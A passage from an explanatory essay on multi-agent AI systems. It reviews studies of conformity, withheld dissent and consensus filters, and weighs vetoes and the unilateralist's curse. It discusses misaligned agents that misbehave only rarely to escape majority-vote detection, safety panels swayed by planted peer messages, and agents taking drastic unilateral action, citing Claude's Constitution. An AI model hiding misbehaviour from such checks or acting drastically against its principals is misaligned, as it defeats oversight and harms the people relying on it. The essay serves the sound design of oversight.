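To find the cause, the researchers made every agent disclose all its facts in the first round on 18 of the tasks. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 3.7% to 92.6%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 17.3% to 98.2%. The agents could draw the right conclusion once they had the facts. Sah and Stiglitz assumed that reviewers pass on only a yes or a no because sharing everything they know takes too much effort or is impossible. Software agents can often attach the document itself, with much less effort than a committee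 of people would need, so an operator who collects only their votes may be discarding evidence unnecessarily.

Disagreement is not a very reliable clue to which agent has unshared facts. Babu and colleagues designed software that selects which agent speaks next. For some steps it picks the agent whose view differs most from the group's, on the assumption that this agent is the most likely to have new information. When they tested this rule at every step, it made the discussion worse on average by their measure of progress. Removing the step that requests facts from an agent that has said little lowered accuracy more than removing the step that requests an explanation from a dissenter.

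### If most agents are aligned

A defender of filtering may reply that we can identify the misaligned agent from the vote, without judging its output. If 99 agents in 100 are aligned, the one that disagrees with the rest is probably the misaligned one.

Whether this is true depends on how often aligned agents deviate. Suppose that 1% of agents are misaligned and always deviate. If aligned agents deviate on one request in 1,000, then 91% of deviating agents are misaligned. If they deviate on one request in 100, the share falls to 50%, and at one in ten it is 9%. Honest disagreement can be common among agents that take many steps. In Mehta's experiment, runs of the same model often disagreed.

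A misaligned agent may also behave normally most of the time. If it misbehaves on only one request in 100, even when aligned agents deviate just once in 1,000 requests, only about 9% of deviations come from misaligned agents.

The defender's better argument is that a deviating agent is probably mistaken, whatever its motives, because aligned agents are usually right. This is a sound reason to follow the majority on a typical request. Honest mistakes are worth removing too, and if harmful deviations outnumber warranted ones by 1,000 to one, the cost rule favours the filter unless losing a warranted dissent is over 1,000 times as bad as a harmful action. But aligned agents can lack a crucial fact, as in case B, where all five copies are trying to help the company and four of them are wrong.

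Condorcet's theorem assumes that voters are usually right and that they err independently. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Franz Dietrich argues that nobody can have evidence for both assumptions at once. Copies of a language model are an example. Their samples on one request are independent, but the operator doesn't know whether they are usually right on that request. The operator can measure their accuracy over a large test set, but across those requests the errors aren't independent, because they cluster on certain ones. A finding that 99% of agents are aligned is also an average over many requests, so most of them could still go wrong on the request about the old records.

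## Does discussion before the vote protect dissent?

In case B, the copy that found the court order could show it to the other four before anyone votes. A 4 to 1 vote to delete the records might then become a 5 to 0 vote to keep them. Li and colleagues found similar gains when they made agents disclose all their facts at the start.

But the majority can also influence the dissenter. When the fifth copy learns that the other four favour deletion, it may drop its objection before the software counts the votes. Under a simple majority this changes nothing, because the company deletes the records whether the vote is 4 to 1 or 5 to 0. It matters if the company requires unanimity or sends split votes to a person, because the objection would have blocked the deletion or sent it for review. Discussion can also turn a correct majority into a wrong one if something misleading sways enough voters.

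### How often agents give up a right answer

Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, tested four fairly small models (7 to 9 billion parameters) on 2,500 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered a question alone, then read short replies from six simulated peers, written from templates such as "I go with (B)", and answered again. In one condition all six peers gave the right answer, in another all six gave the same wrong answer, and in a mixed condition three gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one.

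| Change of answer | Mixed peers | Unanimous peers |
|---|---|---|
| From right to wrong (harmful revision) | 15.6% | 62.9%, when all were wrong |
| From wrong to right (beneficial revision) | 32.7% | 51.5%, when all were right |

Unanimous wrong peers raised harmful revision by 47 percentage points, while unanimous right peers raised beneficial revision by only 19. Qu and colleagues conclude that models are much easier to mislead than to correct. This comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because the right answer already had the most support in the mixed condition. With unanimous peers, the rates were closer, at 62.9% for harmful revision and 51.5% for beneficial revision. Some of the remaining gap may exist because the questions a model first got wrong were probably harder. The peers also gave no reasons that could have helped a model solve a problem it had got wrong.

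The 62.9% is the important figure for a lone dissenter who is right, because it means that models kept only 37% of their right answers when six peers agreed on a wrong one. The models varied widely, with Qwen2.5-7B giving up 95.5% of its right answers and Gemma-2-9B only 18.4%. But Qwen also corrected 98.2% of its wrong answers when the peers were right, and Gemma only 5.0%. The two models differed mainly in how readily they followed their peers, and neither was good at telling when to follow them.

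Unanimous peers also made errors converge. When all six peers gave the same wrong answer, 56.8% of the answers that were already wrong changed to match it. This is bad for a plurality vote, in which a right answer often wins only because the wrong votes are split among different answers.

Two common prompting techniques made models less likely to revise their answers but no better at judging when to revise. When all the peers were wrong, asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced harmful revision from 64% to 37%, and asking the model to reconsider at the end reduced it to 41%. Both techniques also reduced beneficial revision. When all the peers were right, the request to reconsider reduced it from 53% to 33%.

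### Two routes to a wrong consensus

Whether a correct minority grows or disappears depends on what its members say and how others respond. *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld* (Mansuri, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes this with a mathematical model in which every agent has a private answer and a public one. In each round, an agent sees the public answers of q others. If most of them contradict its private answer, it states the majority's answer with probability c, the withholding rate. If it does, it also adopts that answer privately with probability a, the internalisation rate.

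An agent that states its own answer reconsiders it with probability ρ multiplied by the share of visible answers that differ from it. An agent that reconsiders reaches the right answer with probability r.

Suppose that one agent is right and nearly all the others are wrong. With probability c · a, it withholds its answer and then loses it. With probability 1 − c, it speaks. Each of the q agents that see its statement then reconsiders with probability ρ/q, so the statement corrects ρr agents on average. The speaker faces nothing but disagreement, however, and talks itself out of the right answer with probability ρ(1 − r). The difference between these two effects is the net correction rate:

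γ = ρr − ρ(1 − r) = ρ(2r − 1)

The correct minority grows if (1 − c)γ is greater than c · a, which is the same as saying that c is below a critical value:

c* = γ / (γ + a)

For example, if a = 0.5, ρ = 1 and r = 0.8, then γ is 0.6 and c* is about 0.55. At a withholding rate of 0.3, the gain of 0.42 outweighs the loss of 0.15 and the minority grows. At a rate of 0.7, the gain is 0.18 and the loss is 0.35, so the minority dies out.

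A group can therefore reach a wrong consensus because dissenters stay silent (high c), or because they speak but change few minds and soon adopt the majority's answer themselves. In the second case, γ is low or a is high, so c* is low and even a little withholding exceeds it. Telling agents to speak up helps only in the first case.

Mansuri and colleagues tested this on nine language models, including recent ones such as Gemini 3.8 Flash. Five copies of a model acted as a hiring panel in a hidden-profile task, with a shared briefing that favoured the weaker of two candidates. In each of three rounds, every agent published a recommendation and could disclose one of its private notes. The researchers also asked each agent separately for its private answer, which the other agents never saw.

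The further a group's withholding rate was above its critical value, the less discussion improved its accuracy. Telling models to value agreement increased withholding, and telling them to answer honestly even when everyone else disagreed reduced it. Models that reason before answering withheld less than the others, but their withholding rates stayed above their critical values under every instruction because they internalised the majority's answer so readily.

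Switching reasoning off had no consistent effect on withholding, but it raised both the net correction rate and the gain from discussion in all six models tested, and lowered internalisation in most of them. (Gemini doesn't allow reasoning to be switched off, so the researchers used its lowest setting.) The reasoning models also tended to disclose notes that supported their own choice, which kept the group from seeing evidence for the stronger candidate. This is not a good argument for switching reasoning off in general, because the agents only had to count findings for each candidate, a task on which reasoning adds little.

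To test cause and effect, the researchers overwrote the public answers of four models. Discussion lost nearly all its benefit when every agent had to state the visible majority's answer. Replacing the public answers with the private ones helped only GPT-4o mini, an older model. The other three already gave the same answer in public and in private, so withheld dissent was not limiting their performance.

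The mathematical model does not include the evidence agents share, which is probably why it underestimates how often groups recover from a wrong majority. Groups recovered when agents shared their private notes. The estimated withholding rate also includes some agents that were not withholding dissent but had changed their minds because of a newly disclosed note. On MuSiQue, a set of questions whose answers require facts from several documents, the model predicted no recovery, but discussion still helped.

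### What remains after an agent yields

Ni and Zou (2026), in *Silent Dissent*, looked for traces of disagreement in a model's internal activations rather than in its private answers, which are still written in response to a prompt. They used statements such as "The capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located is", which a model completes by way of an intermediate fact, Spain, which they call the bridge. An agent first answers "Madrid", then sees three scripted peers answer "Rome", and answers again. Nobody mentions Spain, so if the agent now says "Rome", any sign of Spain in its activations comes from its own processing.

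To find such signs, Ni and Zou used a technique called the Jacobian lens. It takes the activations at a middle layer, estimates their average effect on the final layer, and converts the result into a ranking of every token in the vocabulary. Tokens near the top are those the model is close to outputting. They measured how often the bridge was among the top 100 tokens, out of at least 128,000, and subtracted the rate for an unrelated entity. A score of 0.85 means the bridge appeared there 85 percentage points more often than the unrelated entity.

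| Model | Agents that yielded | Bridge score after yielding | Yielded with first answer hidden | Bridge score with first answer hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 0.85 | 89% | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 0.22 | 73% | 0.29 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 0.24 | 36% | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 0.03 | 71% | 0.25 |

The last two columns come from a test in which the agent could not see its own first answer. The bridge was still detectable in all four models, so they must have derived it from the question rather than worked back from "Madrid" to Spain.

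This shows that an agent can process the fact behind the right answer while stating a wrong one, but not that the agent disagrees with what it says. A mention of the Sagrada Familia may lead the model to represent Spain whatever answer it is about to give. Agents that yielded also showed signs of representing the bridge behind their peers' answer, which in this example would be Italy. Ni and Zou say they use "dissent" to mean a represented premise, not a belief.

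Better evidence comes from an experiment that strengthened the bridge in the activations of agents that had yielded. In Qwen3.5-4B, this brought back the original answer in 41% of cases, compared with 8% for an unrelated bridge. In Qwen3.6-27B the figures were 19% and 9%, and in Gemma and Llama strengthening the bridge had no effect. The Qwen models could still use the abandoned premise, at least when it was strengthened, so "dissent" is a more reasonable word for them than for the other two.

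A low score does not prove that an agent was persuaded. When a coordinator ordered agents to give a certain answer regardless of what they believed, the bridge almost disappeared in three of the four models.

Ni and Zou compared counting these hidden answers with counting the stated ones in free debates among three copies of a model. After the first round of debate, the most common stated answer was right more often than the most common hidden one in all four models, by 2 to 8 percentage points.

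### When every voter reads the same message

Hu and Qu (2026), in *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels*, measured how conformity affects a panel's vote. Six models with 7 to 32 billion parameters labelled content from six datasets as safe or unsafe, once alone and once after reading a message from six simulated peers, who existed only as text in the prompt. The reviewers never saw one another's votes, but they all read the same kind of message. In one version, all six peers gave the wrong label, and in the control version they all abstained. The panel flagged an item if at least four of the six reviewers called it unsafe.

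| Harmless items flagged as unsafe | Average reviewer | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers alone | 36.4% | 21.6% |
| Peers abstain | 56.5% | 43.0% |
| Peers say "unsafe" | 87.5% | 100% |

Voting reduced false alarms in the first two conditions and increased them in the third. For example, all six reviewers called the question "What's the best way to gut a fish?" safe when judging alone but unsafe after the message.

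The mathematics of voting explains the reversal. If six reviewers each err 87.5% of the time, independently of one another, at least four of them err together 97% of the time. Using each reviewer's own error rate instead of the average, Hu and Qu predict 100%. The message made most of the reviewers wrong before the vote, and voting then raised the error rate further, as Condorcet's theorem predicts.

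The panel's miss rate for harmful items rose only from 6.3% to 7.7%, although the average reviewer's rose from 8.2% to 22.1%. In the three datasets where the researchers compared pushes in both directions, reviewers followed 75% of those towards "unsafe" and only 17% of those towards "safe". This bias towards "unsafe" is still a problem, because a panel that flags everything is useless as a filter. When a supposed senior authority called harmful content safe, Qwen2.5-7B reversed 99% of its correct verdicts and Llama-3.1-8B reversed 76%, while two other models reversed none.

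In a smaller test, OpenAI's newer GPT-5.4 mini also changed its verdict on 12% to 58% of harmless items, depending on the dataset, compared with 8% to 20% for the older GPT-4.1 mini.

### Five models debate moral dilemmas

Scripted peers can't respond to an argument. In *The Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, Todorov, Müller and colleagues gave five models from different developers 1,000 dilemmas in which a self-driving car with failed brakes must kill one of two groups. Each model first voted privately and gave its reasons. If the models disagreed, they read one another's votes and reasons and debated for up to five rounds. They were unanimous on 36% of the dilemmas before debate and on 95% after it.

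The researchers compared the votes with those of people in the Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected 40 million decisions. For each of nine attributes, such as being human rather than an animal, they calculated how much it changed the probability that the car would spare a group. The average gap between models and people was 0.209 for the models' pooled first votes and 0.315 for the groups' final decisions. The gap for humans versus animals grew the most, from 0.03 to 0.37, because the groups settled on a near-absolute rule of saving humans. For age and gender, debate brought the models closer to people.

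The odds that a model would change its vote were about 27 times as high if it started in the minority. The paper calls this "minority-to-majority persuasion", meaning that minority members joined the majority. The Qwen model in the group began closest to human preferences, with a gap of 0.111, but it changed its vote most often and ended with a gap of 0.320.

Debate may not be the only cause of the shift. Pooled first votes include every minority vote, while a group decision records only the winner. If five models each independently spare the humans 80% of the time, a majority vote without debate spares them 94% of the time. Todorov and colleagues compared the final decisions with the pooled votes, not with a majority vote on the first answers, so their result combines the effects of debating and of choosing a winner. The five models' individual gaps before debate also averaged 0.277, so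 the groups did only slightly worse than a typical member. The researchers point out that the result does not show that the decisions were morally worse.

Minorities did sometimes gain support. In one dilemma, the car could continue and kill a woman crossing legally, or swerve and kill a man crossing illegally. Only Qwen voted to continue, but its stated reason, protecting people who obey the law, supported swerving. Over the next two rounds, Llama and DeepSeek switched to continuing for a different reason, that swerving would actively cause harm. By then Qwen had switched to swerving, and the group never agreed. A dissenter can win support for a position that its own argument contradicts, so persuading others is weak evidence that the dissent was warranted.

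### Independent answers first

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report commissioned by the Australian government, recommends blind voting to protect against conformity. Each agent gives its first answer without seeing the others', and the order in which agents contribute varies. Blind voting does not help with errors that models share even without contact.

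The main benefit of a first vote before discussion is a record of any split. In case B, the company would know that one copy objected, even if that copy later gave in. The early vote also protects first answers from a misleading message in the discussion, though not from one in the request itself. Agents may also yield less often if they can see their first answers during the discussion. In the experiment by Ni and Zou, this was true of three of the four models, but Llama yielded more often.

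Collecting first answers protects dissent only if the software then uses them. The models in the Moral Machine experiment voted privately before they debated, but nearly all their disagreements disappeared from the final decisions.

What independent answers forgo is the exchange of evidence, which could have saved the records in case B and which hidden-profile tasks require.

An operator can get some of both benefits by separating evidence from opinions. The agents answer independently, exchange the documents they found without saying how they voted, and then answer again. The software keeps both sets of votes. If the four copies change their votes after reading the court order, they have a reason that a person can check. If an objection disappears without any new document appearing, the software can treat the request as still in dispute. None of these studies tested this procedure, and agents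 may still choose documents that favour their own side, as the reasoning models did on the hiring panel. It would also be expensive, because every request needs two rounds of answers and many first-round objections would go to a person for review.

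## Should one dissenting agent be able to stop an action?

If an agent still objects after the discussion, the operator has to decide how much power to give the objection. A veto rule would save the records in case B, where only one copy objects. But it would also give a veto to every other copy, including any that has misread the request, and the more agents have a veto, the more likely one is to stop an action by mistake.

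### The unilateralist's curse

The same problem arises when any member of a group can start something alone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, give the example of Thomas Austin, an Australian landowner who imported a dozen or two rabbits in 1859 for hunting. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. Many other people could have imported rabbits, and it took only one who underestimated the harm. Bostrom and colleagues use the term "unilateralist's curse" because the outcome depends on whoever is most optimistic about the action, even if everyone in the group wants what is best for all.

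In their model, an action has a true value V, which no agent knows. Each agent's estimate is V plus a random error, independent of the others' errors, and the agent favours the action if its estimate is positive. Suppose that there are five agents, that V is −1, and that the errors follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An agent then favours this harmful action whenever its error is above 1, which has a probability of 15.9%. If any of the five may act alone, the action happens with probability

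1 − (1 − 0.159)⁵ ≈ 58%

The action happens 3% of the time if it needs a majority of the five agents, and about 0.01% of the time (0.159⁵) if it needs all five.

Unanimity has the opposite problem with good actions. If V is +1, each agent wrongly opposes the action 15.9% of the time, so at least one of the five blocks it 58% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues call this spoiling and treat it as the same curse with the sign reversed. One of their examples is the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. These are the results for every possible threshold:

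| Approvals needed out of five | Action worth −1 goes ahead | Action worth +1 is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 0.01% |
| 2 | 18% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 3% | 3% |
| 4 | 0.3% | 18% |
| 5 | 0.01% | 58% |

A simple majority is the only threshold that guards equally against taking a harmful action and blocking a good one. Letting a single agent trigger or block an action becomes more error-prone as the group grows, because the highest and lowest of many estimates tend to be further from the true value than those of a few. With only four agents who can each act alone, the harmful action happens about half the time.

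The differences between these rules shrink when agents make the same errors. If all five agents made identical errors, they would always vote the same way, and the harmful action would go ahead 16% of the time under every rule in the table. Copies of one model share some errors but not all, so giving each copy a veto would stop fewer harmful actions than the last row suggests, and also fewer harmless ones.

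### Comply in action, defy in thought

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity. When people who share a concern for the common good could each start or spoil something alone, each should be less willing to do so, by just enough to cancel the group's bias. They describe three ways to achieve this.

The first is for the agents to share their information and reasoning before anyone decides. This may be slow, and disagreement can persist even when everyone has the same facts.

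The second is for each agent to correct its own estimate. An agent's decision to act alone matters only if nobody else would have acted, which means that all the others thought the action was bad, so the agent has reason to doubt its own judgement. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how much caution is best when the true values of possible actions are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. With two agents, each should act only if its estimate is above 0.54, and with four, only if it is above 1. The four-agent threshold cuts the chance that someone takes an action worth −1 from 50% to 9%, while an action worth +1 still goes ahead 94% of the time.

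By symmetry, four agents with vetoes should each object only if their estimate is below −1. They would then block 9% of the actions worth +1 instead of 50%, and still block 94% of those worth −1. Much of the wrongful blocking therefore happens because agents use the veto whenever they are slightly against something. An operator could tell its agents to vote against an action if they have mild doubts, but to veto it only if they expect serious harm. The operator would have to test whether the agents can follow that instruction.

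The third way is for everyone to keep their own opinion but accept a group decision. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) uses the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought", which also appears in the 2016 version of the paper. Almost any procedure that gives the decision to the group or to one member works. Even letting the tallest person decide would reduce the chance of the harmful action from 58% to 16%, since only one person's error would then matter. More sensible options are to follow existing laws and customs, to hold a majority vote, or, if the agents cannot communicate, to act only if one expects that a majority would approve.

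Applied mechanically, that last rule gives the wrong answer in case B. The copy that has read the court order can predict that the other four will vote for deletion. Because the principle applies to blocking an action as well as starting one, the copy would have to withhold its objection. This would be a mistake, because the other four formed their opinions without reading the order. The copy should first share the order, then ask how the others would vote after reading it.

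It also matters who gets a vote. Bostrom and colleagues normally give votes to the agents who can carry out the action, but they think a wider vote may be fairer in a case where two of three such agents are in favour and nearly all of the millions of people affected are against. In the running example, the five copies can delete the records, but the company and the court, which the deletion would affect, have no vote.

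### Useful dissidents

The obvious objection is that the world has often benefited from people who defied the majority. Bostrom and colleagues raise this objection and concede that it isn't clear the world would have been better off if everyone had followed their principle. Their example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War. Most people with access to the documents presumably thought that leaking them was wrong, so Ellsberg would not have leaked them if he had followed the result of an imagined vote among those people.

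"The Unilateralist's Curse" offers several replies to cases like Ellsberg's. People may remember the lone actors who succeeded better than those who failed. A wider electorate, including people without access to the documents, might have supported Ellsberg. And the curse may have done some good in the past by offsetting excessive deference to authority, especially before the Enlightenment. This last reply is a large concession, because it implies that a principle of conformity makes decisions worse when the pressure to conform is already strong enough. The principle is therefore only a presumption that depends on how much of that pressure already exists.

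*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that this pressure is still strong. People like to agree with their friends, institutions punish dissenters, and better ways of doing things are hard to find. It concludes that acting alone does far more good than harm in most areas, and that people who want to prevent a particular action should point to the specific harm it would do. Its examples of beneficial lone actors include Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who had colleagues wash their hands before deliveries; Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery; and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of incoming American missiles to be false.

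A list of heroes can't show how often lone action goes well, because it leaves out people like Austin. The examples also differ in ways that matter for a filter. Petrov helped to prevent an irreversible action, as a veto would. Semmelweis introduced a new practice instead of blocking one, but handwashing was easy to try and easy to stop. Tubman acted against people who had no concern for the common good, so the model of the curse does not apply. One commenter on the essay similarly argues that many of those who kept the Pentagon Papers secret had taken part in what the papers revealed.

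Copies of an AI agent that answer separately don't influence one another. But Qu, Fu and Hu found that agents often give up correct answers once they see each other's. A rule that also makes them defer when acting would add to this existing bias toward conformity.

Another commenter imagines a population in which 90% of people take their opinions from the same guru. Anything the guru supports then looks like the majority view, although it is one person's opinion. Four copies of a model that skipped the same folder are in much the same position. The commenter suggests that people should form their own views, since agreement is strong evidence only among people who think independently, but combine those views before taking important actions. This is close to the slogan of Bostrom and colleagues, and software can follow it easily by recording every copy's objection, even when the group overrules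 it.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks that existing institutions handle most cases. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because later stages of testing exist to catch such problems. Entrepreneurs are right to pursue ideas that most people consider worthless, because the market eliminates the failures. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for small risks of extreme harm, areas with weak regulation, and new technologies, and he notes that future AI combines all three.

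The drug example suggests that an operator should put vetoes at the last step before an effect that nobody can undo. An odd email draft does little damage if a person reads it before it goes out, and blocking unusual drafts would lose some good ideas.

### Hard to start, easy to stop

For AI agents, this leads to an asymmetric rule: a risky or irreversible step needs broad agreement, so a few objections are enough to stop it. In the running example, the rule blocks the payment and keeps the records. It does not satisfy neutrality, one of the conditions in May's theorem, because it treats "act" and "wait" differently.

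If every agent must vote for or against, requiring all five approvals is the same as letting one objection stop the action. The two rules differ when agents may abstain. For example, an operator could require three approvals and no objections, so that a copy without access to the relevant files could abstain without blocking the action.

The number of approvals to require depends on the stakes, as it did for the committees that Sah and Stiglitz studied. If good and bad actions are equally common, and agents recognise them as well as in the model above, requiring four approvals instead of three is worthwhile if a bad action does more than about 5 times as much harm as a good one does good. Requiring five instead of four is worthwhile only if that ratio is above about 150. The ratio might well be that high for deleting legally protected records, but it would be far lower for filing an invoice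 in the wrong folder.

A further argument for a low bar to stopping is that the danger may be visible to very few agents. If each copy has a 20% chance of opening the folder with the court order, usually one copy of five finds it, or none does. Suppose also that each copy wrongly objects to 2% of good actions, and that the copies' mistakes are independent. The number of objections needed to stop an action then has these effects:

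| Objections needed | Good actions halted | Deletions stopped in case B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.6% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.4% | 26% |
| 3 | 0.01% | 6% |

The majority rule in the last row almost never halts a good action, but it misses 94% of the dangerous deletions. A single veto stops two thirds of these deletions. It can't stop the rest because no copy opens the folder.

### What a veto costs

The price of the single veto is the 9.6% in the first row:

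1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 9.6%

This figure depends on how much the copies' wrong objections overlap. The five copies halt 2% of good actions if they all wrongly object to the same requests, and 10%, the highest possible rate, if their mistakes never coincide.

The chance of wrongly stopping a task grows quickly with its length. If an agent system takes ten steps and a single objection can stop any of them, 64% of tasks made up entirely of good steps will stop at least once. If only one of the ten steps is irreversible and the veto applies only there, the figure falls back to 9.6%. A single-objection veto is therefore practical for a few steps but not for all of them.

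A rate of 2% may also be optimistic. In the experiments of Watts and Sokol, which used older OpenAI models, each checker rejected 4.7% of good replies from the customer-service chatbot. On a mathematics problem where a user pressed the model to accept a wrong answer, each checker rejected 27% of good replies. If any one of five such checkers could have blocked a reply, and their errors were independent, they would have blocked 21% of good replies in the first task and 79% in the second.

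In the chatbot test, it took three objections to block a reply. The checkers blocked 137 replies, only one of which was good, but some unsafe replies still got through.

Rejecting a reply did little harm in that experiment because the chatbot wrote another one and the checkers voted again. Asking again about an action can defeat the purpose of the veto. Suppose the company's software responds to an objection by asking five fresh copies about the same deletion. The chance that none of them opens the folder is 33% each time, so the records are deleted within three attempts 70% of the time. An objection to an irreversible action has to remain in force until someone has dealt with it.

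In most businesses, a person reviews each objection, so an objection delays an action instead of permanently blocking it. Suppose a company's agents propose 1,000 irreversible actions a year, nearly all of them good, and each review costs $1,000. If five copies each wrongly object to 2% of good actions, they would send about 96 good actions to review, at a cost of $96,000. If a wrongful deletion costs $50,000, the veto has to prevent about two a year to pay for itself. If reviews cost $100, preventing one every five years would be enough.

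This system would halt some kinds of request too often. If each copy randomly refuses a borderline request 20% of the time, as could happen with the unstable requests that Larsen studied, five copies would halt 67% of such requests, the same rate at which they stop the deletion in case B. The reviewer would see the same vote in both cases and would need the dissenting copy's reasons to tell them apart.

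A veto also lets one of the five copies halt everything the company does if that copy is misaligned or an attacker can send it false warnings. Requiring two objections stops a single copy from doing this, but it also means ignoring a lone copy that is right, and it does not help if the same false warning reaches every copy. Letting a person overrule objections limits the damage to the effort of reviewing them, but a person who has dismissed 95 false alarms may not read the 96th carefully.

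### When doing nothing does the harm

All of this assumes that waiting is safe, but delay can do great damage when an agent is supposed to close a security hole during an attack or call an ambulance.

Engineers who design industrial safety systems have a long-standing answer, which is to decide first which state of the plant is safe. In a chemical plant, this is usually a shutdown. Shutting down is itself an action, and the system is built to make that action easy. In a one-out-of-two arrangement, two sensors watch the same pressure and either one can shut the plant down. In a two-out-of-three arrangement, at least two of three sensors must report danger, which is von Neumann's majority organ again. Suppose that each sensor misses a real danger 1% of the time and raises a false alarm 1% of the time, independently of the others:

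| Arrangement | Misses a real danger | Shuts down for nothing |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1% | 1% |
| One out of two | 0.01% | 2% |
| Two out of three | 0.03% | 0.03% |

Shutting down a plant when either of two sensors signals danger is the safest option, but it doubles the number of false shutdowns. These cost money, and restarting a plant can be dangerous. Requiring two out of three sensors to agree misses slightly more real dangers but causes far fewer false shutdowns, so the third sensor is a good investment in many plants.

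Shared causes narrow the difference, as they do for language models. If one in twenty missed dangers comes from a cause that affects every sensor at once, such as a calibration error, the miss rates become about 0.06% and 0.08%. Engineers therefore also try to use sensors of different types.

The comparison with AI agents is limited because a working pressure sensor will detect high pressure, so two of three sensors usually agree when the danger is real. In case B, a copy that works normally has only a 20% chance of finding the court order. A two-out-of-three rule that works well when every voter can detect the danger therefore works poorly when only one of them finds the evidence.

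The engineers' approach can still be applied to urgent cases. For each type of request, the operator should decide which outcome it could recover from and let a few agents steer towards that outcome. For deletions and payments, that outcome is waiting. For a suspected gas leak, it is raising the alarm, and one agent should be able to do so. Similarly, mistakenly shutting off a server suspected of being compromised may do less harm than waiting for a vote, provided that someone can switch the server on again.

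Sometimes neither acting nor stopping is safe. An aircraft can't shut down mid-flight, and a patient may be harmed by a drug or by going without it. A general preference for stopping doesn't help in these cases, so the reasonable rule is to follow the weight of the evidence, which often means siding with the majority, and to bring in a person as early as possible.

### The submarine B-59

A famous story about a single veto comes from the Cuban missile crisis. On 27 October 1962, American warships dropped small explosive charges around the Soviet submarine B-59 to force it to the surface. The Americans did not know it carried a nuclear torpedo. In the popular version, three officers had to agree before the submarine could fire it, two were in favour, and Vasily Arkhipov's refusal prevented a nuclear war.

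The testimony comes largely from Vadim Orlov, who led a radio-intelligence team on board and whose recollections appeared about forty years later. According to Orlov, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, had no contact with Moscow, thought war might already have begun, and angrily ordered the crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo. Savitsky then talked to Arkhipov and the political officer, Ivan Maslennikov, calmed down, and decided to surface. Orlov does not describe a two-to-one vote, and other veterans of the operation have disputed parts of his account.

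In a 1997 talk, Arkhipov described the danger after the submarine had surfaced. American aircraft flew low over it with searchlights and fired their guns nearby, which a captain could easily have taken for an attack.

B-59 is therefore weak evidence for a formal veto. If Orlov is right, it helped that the captain consulted two colleagues before doing something irreversible, and that they could influence him. This supports pausing for a second opinion before such a step, which a veto rule also requires. But a single case with a good outcome can't show how often the same arrangement would fail, for instance if the colleagues had shared the captain's belief that war had begun.

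### Refusing as one of many hands

An operator can decide what an objection does, but a developer can also train a model to treat refusing and intervening differently. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave and why. One passage concerns illegitimate seizures of power, which have always needed the cooperation of many people, such as soldiers and officials, and which fail when enough of them refuse. AI could remove this check by doing their work. Anthropic therefore wants Claude to see itself as one, or perhaps many, of the "many hands" that a power grab requires, and to refuse to help, even if the request comes from Anthropic.

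A refusal of this kind is weaker than a veto. If one soldier won't fire on protesters, the other soldiers still can. The check works because many people decide separately and enough of them refuse. With copies of one model, an organiser who depends on them loses every copy at once if the model reliably refuses, but adding copies adds no protection if it reliably complies.

A consensus filter can remove the protection that agents provide by refusing illegitimate orders. Suppose that each of five copies independently recognises an illegitimate order 30% of the time and refuses it. A majority vote would refuse only 16% of the time, and otherwise the software would carry out the order and discard any refusals. If one refusal were enough to block the order, it would be blocked 83% of the time, at least until someone reviewed it. The veto would achieve little if the reviewer were the person who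 gave the order, so these objections would have to go to someone else.

Most of the time, however, Anthropic wants Claude to keep "a strong prior towards conventional, expected behavior". The example is an agent that discovers evidence of a massive financial fraud while working on a task. Anthropic gives several reasons for caution:

- The agent may not know about an innocent explanation, or about an investigation already under way.
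- It often can't check the evidence, take time to reflect or ask a colleague.
- Someone may have planted the evidence to provoke a harmful reaction.
- A chain of plausible steps can lead to a conclusion that would do damage if the agent acted on it.
- The same mistake may occur in many conversations at once.

The last reason is the unilateralist's curse on a very large scale. If a model wrongly concludes in one of every 10,000 conversations that it must take drastic action, a million conversations will produce about 100 such mistakes. Each copy can't see the other conversations, so it can't tell that its conclusion is an outlier.

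If Claude thinks it should deviate, Anthropic wants it to choose the most cautious option, such as raising concerns or declining to continue, over drastic action of its own. This has the same asymmetry as a rule that makes risky actions hard to start and easy to stop. It would let the fifth copy refuse to delete the records, but not lock the other copies out of the archive.

Anthropic warns that an unhelpful response is never automatically safe. It wants Claude to raise concerns before a task begins where possible, because abandoning work halfway can do more harm than either finishing it or never starting. Its comparison is to a surgeon, who should decline an operation beforehand instead of stopping in the middle. An operator who gives agents a veto has the same reason to collect objections before the first irreversible step. If the company's software has already deleted half the records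 when the fifth copy objects, stopping saves the other half. But if the software is halfway through moving the records to a new system, stopping may leave both the old and new archives incomplete.

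## What further evidence can show that the minority is right?

A person or program reviewing a halted action still has to decide whether the lone copy is right, and needs evidence other than the vote count. This could be the record of a discussion, the output of a calculation, a document, or a voter's results on other questions.

Any method that overrides the majority on such evidence will produce some rescues and some regressions. Its effect on accuracy is the difference between them:

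change in accuracy = (rescues − regressions) / number of cases

In 100 cases, two rescues and no regressions raise accuracy by two points. Twelve rescues and ten regressions raise it by the same amount, but ten people who would have received a right answer then get a wrong one.

### Is the right answer among the votes?

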